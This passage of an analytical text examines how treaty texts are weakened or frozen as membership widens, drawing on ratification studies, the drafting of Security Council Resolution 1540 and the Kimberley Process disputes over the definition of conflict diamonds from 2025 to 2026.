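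Aid appears able to offset the deterrent effect of targets on ratification. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances combined targets, monitoring and enforcement with aid for developing countries, and it had 164 ratifications in the data. The estimated increase of 648 percent, or about seven and a half times as many ratifications, probably overstates what aid can achieve. The study acknowledges that negotiators are most likely to offer aid when a problem requires many poor countries to join, so the need for wide membership may explain some of the aid.

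They also checked whether states prefer treaties whose main body decides by unanimity, since a veto protects a member from unwelcome decisions. They found no significant difference. This is weak but useful evidence that a club may not have to offer vetoes to attract members.

The study has two limits that matter for the objection. It counts a treaty as having enforcement whether the penalties are severe or nominal, so states may have ignored these clauses because they expected nothing to come of them. Its data also begin after negotiations ended, so they miss any dilution made earlier to suit reluctant states, and the authors think their estimate of how far specific targets deter states is probably too low.

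The Montreal Protocol shows that the two studies measure very different things. By the criteria of Bernauer and his co-authors, it has every feature of a deep agreement. Downs and his co-authors count it as shallow, citing research which found that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. A text can be demanding on all six points and still require little that states would not have done anyway. The 2013 results therefore show that demanding features need not deter states from joining, but they do not establish that states will readily join treaties that force large changes in behavior.

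### Common errors

A clause may be missing from the universal text because the problem does not call for it, because another feature serves the same purpose, or because states prefer to handle the matter informally, though readers often assume that reluctant states removed it. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, examined a random sample of 234 international agreements and found provisions for punishment in only a third of them: 46 percent of economic agreements, 17 percent of security agreements and 9 percent of environmental agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause, although the temptation to cheat is large and the consequences could be devastating. Koremenos attributes this to states' preference for handling punishment informally.

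Checking the club's own text and the negotiating drafts for the clause avoids this error. Universal adoption did not remove a clause the club never had. If the club did have it, the next step is to find out whether another treaty or body now provides the penalty. Informal punishment is not always an equal substitute, because it depends on states that are able and willing to impose it.

Another error is to compare the universal text with an ideal one. Hovi and his co-authors distinguish whether an arrangement improved on having none from whether it solved the problem. Helm and Sprinz combine the two by dividing the improvement an arrangement achieved by the improvement a perfect one would have achieved. If a perfect rule would remove 80 points of harm in the coverage example, the universal rule scores 28 divided by 80, or 0.35, and the club's rule scores 0.31 after 10 points of activity have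 moved. Critics who give only the universal rule's low score show that the problem is unsolved, but not whether the club was solving it better.

Freezing is also easy to mistake for dilution. Suppose a club bans twenty dangerous chemicals, a universal treaty adopts the whole list, and manufacturers later invent five more that the treaty's members cannot agree to add. The treaty now covers a smaller share of dangerous chemicals, but nothing was cut from the club's list when the treaty adopted it. Dilution can be detected by comparing the club's text with the universal text at adoption. Detecting freezing requires comparing the universal text with later circumstances and looking for proposed changes that members blocked.

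The distinction affects what a negotiator should do. Harder bargaining over the original list might prevent dilution, but it would do nothing about the five new chemicals, which call for an easier way to amend the list. The date of the comparison also matters, because some standards grow stronger. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with a binding convention that contained mostly general exhortations, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. When a rule has stayed the same, how often the club revised its own version helps show whether universal adoption is to blame.

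## Getting the text adopted: the drafting of Security Council Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 is a useful case for comparing texts because several of its drafts became public. An American proposal to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors became binding on all 191 states then UN members in seven months. One government wrote the first version, five negotiated over it, and fifteen voted on it, while the other 176 could comment but not vote.

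### Seven months of drafting

On 23 September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution that would have every UN member make the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a crime, secure sensitive materials on its territory, and enact "strict export controls consistent with international standards". Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, quotes the speech and traces the drafts that followed. The main treaties on these weapons dealt mostly with states, and some states had not joined them. The exposure a few months later of a smuggling ring run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the father of Pakistan's nuclear bomb, made these gaps hard to ignore.

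Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* divides the work into nearly three months of American drafting, three months of persuading the other four permanent members, and one month of winning over the ten elected members. These stages overlapped. According to Datan, the other permanent members received their first draft in October 2003 and two more in mid-December. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst 2004) reports that the United States discussed the earliest versions only with the United Kingdom, and that Russia had its own informal draft.

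The United States put the text before the full Council on 24 March 2004. The sponsors met the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, on 6 April and issued a revised text on 15 April. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland then obtained an open debate, which is unusual for a draft resolution. At the debate on 22 April, 51 states spoke, 36 of them from outside the Council, and the president asked each to keep to four minutes.

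The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by 15 votes to none. By Pakistan's count, the sponsors had revised the draft three times. The Americans were in a hurry because Pakistan, the member with the most doubts, would take over the Council's presidency from Germany in May.

### The March draft beside the adopted text

The table compares the draft of 24 March, printed in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004), with the final text in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). The last column lists governments that pressed for a change, including some that failed to get it.

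| Subject | Draft of 24 March | Adopted text | Who pressed for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving support to non-state actors | "Calls upon" states not to | "Decides" that states shall not | Unclear |
| Laws against non-state actors obtaining the weapons | "Appropriate effective laws" | The same, "in accordance with their national procedures" | Brazil, to protect national legislatures |
| Security of materials, border and export controls | "Appropriate effective" measures | The same | Switzerland, South Africa and others wanted clearer terms |
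| Trafficking | "Cooperative action" to prevent it | The same | China, before 24 March |
| Promoting treaties against these weapons | All such treaties | Treaties to which the state already belongs | Pakistan; the European Union objected |
| Disarmament | No mention | Two paragraphs of the preamble | Germany, Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement and others |
| Application in time | No mention | "Henceforth", in the preamble | Pakistan |
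| Peaceful uses of the technology | Preamble only | Also among the things states should promote | Algeria and Iran, among others |
| Committee to follow up | Six months at most | Two years at most | Germany, Canada, Chile, the European Union and others |
| States' first reports | Within 90 days | Within six months | Several states, according to France |
| National control lists; help for poorer states | Encouraged | The same | Nobody prominent |
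| Rights and duties under existing treaties | Unaffected | The same | Nobody prominent |
| Legal basis | Chapter VII for the whole text | The same | Brazil, Algeria and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted it limited or dropped |

The change in the first row strengthened the text. A government that helped terrorists obtain a chemical weapon now breaks a binding order from the Council, whereas under the March wording it would only have ignored a request.

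The draft's legal force had also grown while the five permanent members were negotiating it. Datan finds that in mid-December the drafters added the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to two paragraphs, on national laws and domestic controls, and that by January the phrase covered every operative paragraph. Wider negotiation therefore did not weaken the binding force of the sponsors' text.

### China and interdiction

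The United States gave up the word "interdict", the concession that mattered most to it, before the elected members formally received the draft. In May 2003 it had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which a group of governments agreed to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials at sea, in the air and on land. The December drafts of the resolution called on states to cooperate to prevent "and if necessary interdict" such shipments. The word "interdict" remained in the January and February drafts but was gone by 24 March, when the text referred to "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".

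According to Datan, China was the last permanent member to agree, and did so only after the word had been removed. When a reporter asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, whether the deletion had secured China's acceptance, he replied, "Well, look - any other questions?" The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the open debate, shows that China's ambassador told the Council the reference had been removed at China's request.

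How much was lost is open to argument. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say the earlier drafts would have authorized forcible interception of suspect ships where national and international law allowed it. The December wording that Datan quotes looks weaker. It began "Calls upon", so it was not binding, and it covered only action consistent with international law, which already restricted boarding a foreign ship on the high seas without the consent of its flag state. The main loss was probably the Council's endorsement of the American initiative.

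The initiative continued without it. By September 2004 more than 70 states had expressed political support, and the United States had signed treaties with Liberia and Panama, two of the largest ship registries, that let it stop and search their ships in certain circumstances. Those treaties gave the United States firmer rights than a request from the Council would have. A club that loses a clause from the universal text can still pursue it among willing states, unless that text rules this out.

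### What Pakistan obtained

Pakistan had nuclear weapons, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted no further questions about A. Q. Khan. At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), where the Council voted on the resolution, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, listed the changes that had made his country's support possible.

The March draft affirmed the importance of all states adopting the treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize Pakistan, India or Israel as nuclear powers, this amounted to telling them to disarm. The final text refers only to states that are already parties. The European Union argued in the open debate that every state should promote the treaties, whether or not it belonged to them. The sponsors kept the narrower wording, although three of them (France, Spain and the United Kingdom)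 were EU members that had endorsed the EU's statement.

The change weakened the text's support for the treaties, but it removed only an exhortation, since neither version obliged a state to join them. The binding duties to pass laws and control materials still applied to states that had refused to join. New Zealand singled out the fact that the treaties did not bind these states as a major gap that the resolution could begin to fill.

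Pakistan also welcomed the word "henceforth" in a preamble paragraph about responding to proliferation. Akram took it to mean that the resolution covered only events after its adoption. This weakened the resolution little in law, because its requirements that states pass laws and set up controls mostly concerned the future anyway. Politically, the word made the resolution harder to use to press for more information about Khan's network. Akram told the Council after the vote that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections".

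Datan doubts that the text would clearly have covered Khan even without that word. The text defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without the lawful authority of any state, and Khan's network was not clearly separate from the Pakistani state.

At Pakistan's request, the sponsors also moved the paragraphs beginning "Decides" to the front of the resolution. The move did not change any state's obligations, but it let Pakistan treat five paragraphs as binding and the rest as advice.

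Pakistan could not have blocked the resolution. The draft had seven sponsors, including four of the permanent members, and China had accepted it. It needed only one more vote to reach the required nine, and Germany and Chile supported the initiative. The sponsors made concessions to Pakistan because they wanted more than a bare majority. France called the unanimous vote a strong signal, and Spain thought consensus preferable, "although not necessarily" required, when the Council was making rules for everyone. The sponsors probably also thought a resolution against nuclear smuggling would be worth less if Pakistan, the home of the most notorious smuggler, rejected it.

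### Disarmament in the preamble

The most common complaint about the March draft was that it ignored disarmament. Many governments argued that the surest way to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists was to abolish them, and that a text aimed only at their spread suited the countries that already had them. By 15 April the sponsors had amended the preamble to mention the need for states to fulfil their arms control and disarmament obligations. After the open debate they added a paragraph encouraging states to carry out the disarmament treaties they had joined.

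Germany wanted disarmament in the operative part as well but did not get it. It also regretted the lack of explicit language on verification and on security assurances, which are promises by nuclear powers about how they will treat states without nuclear weapons. Algeria sought a reference to zones free of weapons of mass destruction and a call for an early treaty on the resolution's subject, but got neither.

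The United Kingdom argued that bringing in too many other issues would risk deadlock, and Spain warned that too many references to disarmament could dilute the resolution's aim. Four of the seven sponsors had nuclear weapons, so they were reluctant on disarmament, while governments outside the group asked for a more demanding text. Whether the founders wanted more than the newcomers therefore depended on the subject, whereas the common objection to universal adoption assumes that founders want more.

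Datan suspects the drafters expected the demand and left disarmament out to have something to concede. That is a guess about motives, but the tactic would make sense, because the two paragraphs helped to satisfy a widespread grievance without creating any new duty.

### "Appropriate" and "effective"

The resolution's binding clauses require "appropriate effective" laws, physical protection, border controls and export controls, but do not define "appropriate" or "effective". In his speech, Bush had asked for strict export controls that met international standards. Such standards existed, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 40 members, had guidelines for nuclear exports, and the Australia Group, with just over 30, kept a list of items useful for making chemical and biological weapons.

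The undefined words were already in the draft of 24 March, and the clause no longer included the speech's demand for strictness or its reference to international standards. American officials may have softened the language when turning the speech into a legal text, before any other government saw it, or another permanent member may have asked for the change. The wider membership is very unlikely to have been responsible.

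In the open debate, other governments raised conflicting objections. Switzerland said that "appropriate and effective laws" was too imprecise. South Africa wanted a defined list of controlled items, because the same materials are also found in hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Pakistan, however, said that nobody could impose the lists of closed groups on states outside them, and India held that the Council should not prescribe norms on export controls at all.

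A precise standard would have met strong resistance, and the vague one let the sponsors avoid choosing. They presented its vagueness as a virtue. France said the Council was setting the goals and leaving each state free to choose its penalties, regulations and practical measures.

A footnote defines the "related materials" that states must control as items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or by national control lists. The footnote does not specify whether a group's list is relevant to a state outside the group, so two governments can run very different export controls and both claim to comply. Resolution 1540 falls further short of Bush's original request on precision than on any of the other five points for comparing a club's text with a universal one.

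### The committee and its renewals

Monitoring became stronger as the negotiations widened. Before the March draft, states were to report to the Council's president or the UN Secretary-General. Datan says the United States at first resisted any follow-up body and accepted the committee in its final form only two weeks before the vote.

Canada warned that a six-month limit on the committee's mandate would impose impractical deadlines. Germany, Chile and the European Union asked for two years, and Russia for at least one. Pakistan considered the committee unnecessary and feared that it would harass states outside the treaties. The final wording, "no longer than two years", gave those seeking more time a longer mandate and gave Pakistan a fixed limit.

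The committee has two weaknesses that the extra time did not fix. The resolution only "calls upon" states to report, which is weaker than an order. The committee also needs all fifteen Council members to agree, so any one of them can stop it from criticizing a state. France described this requirement as the best guarantee that the Council would apply the resolution dispassionately. By spring 2005 the committee had received 112 national reports, many after the October 2004 deadline, and 79 UN members had not reported.

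Pakistan had accepted the committee on the understanding that it would last two years at most, but the Council has repeatedly extended its mandate. In April 2006 Resolution 1673 added two years and urged fuller implementation, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records. A renewal in 2011 added ten years, and Resolution 2663 of November 2022 extended the mandate to 30 November 2032, for a total of 28 years.

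The committee would have expired each time unless the Council renewed it, so any permanent member could have ended it with a veto, but none did. The renewals continued the monitoring but did not change the duties set in 2004 or define the terms left undefined then. A government that gives its support on the condition that a body be temporary should assume that the body may become permanent.

### May fifteen states legislate for the rest?

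The Council normally uses Chapter VII against a particular threat, such as an invasion. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, Resolution 1540 was only the second time the Council had used those powers to set general rules for all states. The first was Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As Datan points out, that resolution drew on a treaty against terrorist financing that states had recently negotiated. Resolution 1540 drew on no such treaty, so its claim to general consent was weaker.

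Pakistan said the Council "cannot legislate for the world". It argued that fifteen states were not a representative body and that five of them could veto any attempt to enforce their own disarmament obligations. India warned that the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring them, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Mexico worried about the precedent for other new issues on the world agenda. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004), Nepal urged the Council not to play "world legislature, world administration and world court bundled into one".

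The Philippines made a more limited demand, for a hearing but not a vote. Its ambassador said, "Those who are bound should be heard," and the open debate met that demand. By 28 April the Philippines had become a sponsor, and its ambassador told the Council that the gap in existing rules should override "any legal niceties".

The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004) records Malaysia's afternoon statement on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement. The movement supported the resolution's purpose but wanted more time, clearer definitions, a precise mandate for the committee, disarmament in the body of the text, and eventually a treaty negotiated by all states. It also wanted the Council to rely on Article 25 of the UN Charter, under which members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and leave out Chapter VII.

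If Article 25 was enough to make the duties binding, as Brazil and Jordan also argued, the sponsors would have lost little legally by leaving out Chapter VII. Both sides cared about Chapter VII because it also allows sanctions and military force, and a year earlier the United States and Britain had cited an existing resolution as sufficient authority for invading Iraq. The British representative replied that the new text did not authorize enforcement, which would need a new Council decision. The sponsors kept Chapter VII, saying that it showed how serious the threat was and left no doubt that the duties were binding.

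Council members disagreed on whether they were legislating. France stressed that states would write their own laws, while Spain said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Spain's description seems more accurate, because a state required to outlaw a specified activity can choose the wording of its law but not whether to have one.

The sponsors' best argument was speed. The United Kingdom said that treaty talks would take an unknown time and might fail. Chile, an elected member, said that "obstructionist use of the rule of consensus" had so far blocked two such efforts, a protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons and a treaty against producing nuclear material for weapons. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said there was no time for one. Switzerland and South Korea accepted lawmaking by the Council only in exceptional circumstances.

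This argument was soon partly tested. Negotiations in the General Assembly on a convention against nuclear terrorism had stalled when the Council acted, but in April 2005, after seven years of talks, the Assembly adopted the text by consensus. A treaty was therefore slow to negotiate but still possible. However, the convention covered only nuclear terrorism, and states were free not to join it.

### Who was able to weaken the text

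Very little of the loss in Resolution 1540 came from admitting more states to the decision. China, which had a veto, got "interdict" deleted when only five governments were negotiating the text. The draft already left the standard for national controls undefined when the ten elected members formally received it. The deletion fits Underdal's law, because even a small group can dilute its own proposal if one member is both reluctant and indispensable.

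In the final month, the draft gained the narrower treaty language and the word "henceforth", but also a binding first clause and a longer term for the committee. States without a vote had some influence, mostly minor. After the open debate, the text gained its second reference to disarmament and a reference to peaceful uses in its operative paragraphs. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst judge that the debate produced very few amendments and that the real negotiations took place in private.

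Giving all 191 states a vote would probably have produced a weaker text, though the evidence for this is indirect. The General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on the same danger by consensus in 2002. The passage that Iran quoted in the open debate called on states "to support international efforts" to keep the weapons from terrorists, which is far less specific than Resolution 1540's duty to criminalize, secure and control. The comparison is imperfect, because governments may put less effort into the Assembly's recommendations than into a binding text.

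Denying most states a vote may have made the resolution easier to adopt but compliance harder to secure. At a Council debate in February 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council acting as a legislator, and Cuba complained of deliberately ambiguous provisions. But South Africa, El Salvador, Peru and others said that small states found the reporting hard, and New Zealand, speaking for Pacific island countries, asked for help with capacity and resources. The number of reports does not show whether a state that missed the deadline resented the resolution or simply had nobody to write the report.

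## Raising a standard after adoption: the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds

The UN Security Council's fifteen members wrote Resolution 1540 for all other states, and the Council could have tightened it later. In the Kimberley Process, the diamond scheme, any participant can block a change to the rules, including the definition of a conflict diamond, so no small group can tighten them alone. Attempts to widen that definition failed in 2019, 2025 and 2026. The states that openly refused the proposed wording in 2025 wanted a stricter rule.

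### The certificate and the definition

In the 1990s, rebel groups in Sierra Leone, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. Southern African producer states met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to discuss how to stop this trade, which also threatened the reputation of legitimate diamonds. Later that year, the UN General Assembly called for an international certification scheme in Resolution 55/56. Governments negotiated the scheme with diamond companies and campaign groups, and ministers launched it at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002. It took effect in 2003, endorsed by both the General Assembly and the Security Council.

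Under the Kimberley Process's core document, an exporting country seals each shipment of rough (uncut) diamonds in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate that gives its weight and value. The importing country checks the certificate and confirms receipt. Participants also agree not to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. A producer that stays out therefore loses most of its legal market, which gives even a reluctant government a strong reason to join. According to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), the scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries. The European Union and its members count as one participant. Companies and campaign groups attend as observers and cannot block decisions.

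The core document has little legal force of its own. It mostly lists what each participant "should" do, and national laws make those duties binding. Other participants can send a review mission to check a country's controls only if that country consents to the mission and to its size, membership and terms of reference.

Under the document, participants "are to reach decisions by consensus". If they cannot, the chair "is to conduct consultations", and the document provides no further step.

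The Kimberley Process has not changed its definition of conflict diamonds since the scheme began. The definition covers only rough stones that rebels, or groups allied with them, use to pay for fighting meant to weaken a legitimate government. It also ties the term to UN resolutions on the subject.

This definition leaves out a lot of violence. Stones do not count as conflict diamonds when an army kills miners to take over a diamond field, or when a government spends its diamond revenue on invading a neighbor. Mercenaries and criminal gangs count only if they are allied with rebels. Even rebels fall outside the definition if they brutalize a mining community for profit without trying to undermine a government. Diamonds from all these sources can carry a valid certificate, which buyers may reasonably take to mean that nobody was hurt.

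### When participants could agree to act

According to doc.surf's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, participants in 2004 removed the Republic of the Congo, which could not prove the origin of its gems. It had been exporting far more diamonds than its mines could have produced, which suggested smuggling from the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo, a much larger producer. The core document opens the scheme to applicants "willing and able to fulfill the requirements", so participants could treat the removal as a finding that the country did not qualify. The Republic of the Congo returned to the scheme in 2007.

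The Central African Republic came closest to the situation the negotiators had written the definition for. A rebel coalition seized the capital in March 2013, and participants suspended the country's diamond exports that May. In 2015 they agreed to let exports resume from areas that met certain conditions, and in November 2024 they lifted the remaining restrictions. The United States welcomed the decision but called for "enhanced vigilance", according to the jewelry trade magazine JCK. Lifting the embargo required consensus, as imposing it had, so any participant could have kept it in place.

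The campaign groups that observe the scheme consider the embargo's results poor. *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's closing statement at the 2025 plenary (the annual meeting of all participants), argues that embargoes without strong accompanying measures fuel smuggling and violence. A suspended country cannot issue certificates, but people can still carry diamonds across its border and export them under another country's certificate.

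Zimbabwe was a much harder case. In late 2008 its army and police drove informal miners off the Marange diamond fields, and Human Rights Watch put the death toll at more than 200. A review mission in 2009 found serious breaches of the scheme's requirements and recommended suspension. That November the participants instead agreed on a work plan with Zimbabwe that required a monitor to approve exports from Marange.

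Because soldiers and police had done the killing, the stones did not count as conflict diamonds, and critics had to build their case largely on smuggling and weak controls. Zimbabwe could also block its own suspension, and it had the support of neighboring governments.

The work plan gave Zimbabwe's critics some power, since Marange exports now needed approval. Apart from two supervised sales in 2010, they held up agreement on exports until June 2011, when the scheme's Congolese chair announced that exports could resume. The United States, the European Union and others replied that there had been no consensus. In November 2011 participants agreed to let specified mining operations export. Global Witness, a campaign group whose research had helped create the scheme, left a month later in objection to its handling of Zimbabwe, Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela.

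These cases suggest that consensus allows action against a country with few defenders, particularly when the wrongdoers are rebels or smugglers. When the wrongdoer is a government with allies, the more likely outcome is monitoring on terms it accepts.

### The text on the table in 2025

The 2025 attempt came at the end of a three-year review. In May the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of producer governments, submitted new wording. *World Diamond Council applauds breakthrough on broader conflict diamond definition* (Parker, 2025) reported that the council, which represents the industry, praised the wording as a breakthrough. Campaigners could not see what had changed. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”* commended the African effort but found the divisions as deep as before.

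According to Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025), the African proposal extended the definition to non-state armed groups in general, people and organizations under Security Council sanctions, and threats to the welfare of diamond-producing communities. The World Diamond Council's description, reproduced in Parker's *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (2025), adds militias, mercenaries, organized criminal networks and private military companies. That package also covered "systematic or widespread violence", a phrase campaigners had pressed for over more than eight years.

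| Source of the violence | Definition since 2003 | Text backed by African producers and industry | What the refusing states wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels fighting a legitimate government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies | Only as allies of rebels | Covered | Covered |
| People and organizations under Security Council sanctions | Only as rebels or their allies | Covered | Covered |
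| Armies, police and other state forces | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The plenary met in Dubai from 17 to 21 November 2025 and included the first meeting of ministers since Interlaken. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom refused the text because it left out state forces. In *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU argued that diamonds linked to armed conflict, or to systematic or widespread violence by state actors, "must also be labelled 'conflict diamonds'".

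The statement also complained that others had prevented any discussion of Russia, which mines about a third of the world's diamonds and is at war with Ukraine. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reports that many people at the meeting believed the EU was insisting on state actors mainly because of that war. But the demand predated the war, and its supporters had long pointed to armies and police forces that used violence in diamond areas, as Zimbabwe's had at Marange.

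### Sovereignty on both sides

African producers replied that a definition covering state forces would let other governments judge how they used their own armies and police. Their association said it had drafted the text to avoid language affecting participants' sovereignty. The World Diamond Council's president, Feriel Zerouki, argued that the scheme is neither a political nor a security body and cannot intervene in the decisions of sovereign states. The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* (2025) notes that Russia, Mali and the Central African Republic had earlier argued more narrowly that the war in Ukraine was a geopolitical matter outside the scheme's mandate.

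The core document gives this reply some support, since its preamble calls for full respect for state sovereignty. But Ukraine appealed to sovereignty too. Jaff Bamenjo, who then coordinated the campaigners' coalition, told JCK that Ukraine had asked how one participant could use diamond proceeds to attack another. The EU raised the point at the UN General Assembly the following April. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) quoted the preamble's words on sovereignty to the scheme's members and condemned one participant's aggression against another.

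The principle of sovereignty therefore does not settle the dispute. It gives a producer government that fears outside scrutiny of its police a reason to leave state forces out of the definition, but it gives a country under invasion a reason to include them.

### Who was to blame

The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, blamed a "very small minority". In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, bin Sulayem (2025) counted 30 participants in favor, including every African participant at the ministers' meeting, and four against. He told delegates that the countries historically most tied to the profits of blood diamonds were now slowing Africa's attempt to improve matters. The African producers' association named six participants that refused. Both counts may be correct, because bin Sulayem's was for the ministers' meeting and the association's was for the plenary.

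The World Diamond Council accused "a few participants" of choosing "politics over people". Its president said that nobody had disputed the research behind the text or offered better wording.

Campaigners, who had no vote, disagreed with this account. Bamenjo told the closing session that "vetoes came from all sides" and that many participants had in effect asked for special treatment for governments, including those waging war or using excessive force against mining communities. In an interview for IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025), he named African countries, Russia and their allies as the opponents of including state forces.

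Six participants blocked the text that had the most declared support, but Russia and many African producers would have blocked the six's own text if they had put it forward. No text on state forces was acceptable to both groups, and a more skilful chair would probably not have found one. Hans Merket, a researcher and member of the campaigners' coalition, thought the attempt had been "a lost cause" from the outset, because the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

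### The quarrel over the chair

Delegates at the same meeting could not agree on who should chair the scheme in 2026. Israel had already blocked a bid from Qatar. Zimbabwe volunteered and then withdrew at the last minute. The United Arab Emirates offered to stay on for another year, but South Africa objected that the chair was supposed to rotate, and suggested that the secretariat coordinate meetings in the meantime. Some delegates thought this might break the rules.

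The job is also expensive, since the chair's country has to host two international meetings a year. Participants had changed the rules so that two countries could share the cost, but no pair had volunteered.

The plenary gave itself two more weeks to decide, and Diamond World's *India to Chair Kimberley Process in 2026, Says GJEPC* reports that participants approved India as chair by consensus in December. The episode shows how a consensus rule can turn a routine appointment into a contest between rivals. Russia and the EU had each held the chair without much trouble in the previous decade, but by 2025 each could expect the other to veto it. JCK observed that Angola and Zimbabwe, both once controversial, might now find it easier to win the chair.

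### New Delhi, 2026

The next plenary met in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with 51 participants attending in person or online. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's new president, opened by calling for an immediate decision on the definition. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* quotes him as saying that the industry did not need "three more years of back and forth". By the last day he was promising to raise the subject with Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* notes that he did not identify who had prevented agreement.

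Ukraine tried to put the financing of armed conflict with diamond revenues on the agenda, but other participants blocked it. Ukraine blamed Russia and "certain other participants", while an EU spokesperson called it "untenable" that the scheme remained "paralysed by Russia and its allies" (EUalive, *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary*, 2026). For the fourth year running, participants could not agree on a final communiqué.

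They did adopt four administrative decisions, on funding for the secretariat from 2027 to 2029, its 2027 budget, who leads the scheme when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028.

Participants adopt such decisions separately to get around the deadlock. If they recorded all their decisions in one communiqué, a dispute over a sentence about Ukraine could hold up the budget. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) recommended separate adoption as a "best practice" for future gridlocks. It keeps the scheme running, but it works only for decisions to which nobody strongly objects.

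Within about a year, states on both sides had used the veto. Those that wanted a stricter definition of conflict diamonds had blocked a partial reform, and those that wanted to keep Russia's war out of the scheme had blocked discussion of it.

### Narrow from the start

The definition covers little of the violence connected with diamonds, but the drafting history suggests that dilution was not the cause. The South African Government's early *Kimberley Process Working Document* already defined conflict diamonds by their use by rebel movements. Its wording was slightly wider in one respect, since it referred to rebels financing "their activities", which included attempts to overthrow governments but was not limited to them. The limitation to rebels was there before the scheme had any participants who could veto its removal.

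The founders had little reason to want a rule broader than a ban on diamonds that financed rebels. The producer governments that met in Kimberley were worried about rebels and about the reputation of their exports, and the ban addressed both concerns. A rule that covered their own armies would not have served them in the same way. Also, no smaller club had adopted a stricter version that later members could have weakened.

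The rule has since been frozen and, as usual under consensus, each attempt to change it has failed. Ellah Muchemwa, the executive director of the African producers' association, told JCK that there are fewer rebel movements than when the scheme was formed. The same wording therefore covers a smaller part of the problem.

The scheme credits itself with cutting conflict diamonds from 15 percent of the market in the 1990s to 1 percent today, but the figure counts only diamonds that meet its definition, which excludes stones from Marange and Russia. The end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone in 2002, before the first certificate was issued, would alone have greatly reduced the share.

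Monitoring may have weakened even though the text has not. The campaigners' coalition complains that some countries have gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that many visits have become "tick-box" exercises. India's commerce ministry gave a more encouraging account after the New Delhi meeting, citing 54 annual reports for 2025 and six completed reports on review visits. Both accounts can be true, since most participants can file their reports while those that most need a visit avoid one. Monitoring could weaken without any amendment because visits have always required consent.

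### Would the 2025 text have lowered the standard?

The African text kept everything in the existing definition and added militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private military companies. Bamenjo told JCK that leaving out abuses by governments would represent a "lowering of standards", but the existing definition didn't cover state forces either, so the text did not lower the standard in force. He was comparing it with the rule he thought the scheme ought to have, and it did fall short of that rule.

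The simple model of strictness can explain the African veto on state forces, but it still can't explain the Western veto on a partial improvement. Suppose the existing definition is at 1, the African text at 4, and the EU's ideal at 9. A government at 9 should prefer the African text to the existing definition and let it through.

The refusing states may have been thinking about the next negotiation. An amended definition would have become the new default, and governments content with it could then have blocked anything further. The first amendment in more than twenty years would also have reduced the pressure for a second. Zerouki expected the subject to wait until the next review cycle, in 2028, in any case. Refusing a partial reform makes sense for a government that expects a fuller one later, but the scheme's record gives little reason to expect one.

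Merket's explanation fits better. The main issue for the EU and Ukraine in 2025 was Russia, and the African text offered them nothing on it. Worse, the text would have let the scheme advertise a modern definition while certifying Russian stones. A government can reasonably object to endorsing such a label, even if the new rule is stricter than the old one.

It is uncertain how much the wider definition they refused would have helped in practice. The coalition asks how participants would ever decide that particular diamonds met it, since "any such decision would simply be vetoed". That is too sweeping, because participants did suspend the Central African Republic. A wider definition could have helped against a criminal network or militia that no government wanted to protect, but it would have done much less against a private military company backed by a powerful state.

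The same reasoning weakens the Western position. Even if the definition had covered state forces, Russia could have blocked a finding against itself. Six participants rejected the African text, which offered a modest gain in a limited set of cases. The definition they wanted would have stated a stronger principle but had very little chance of being enforced against Russia. On balance, the African text was an improvement, and rejecting it hurt mining communities threatened by armed groups.

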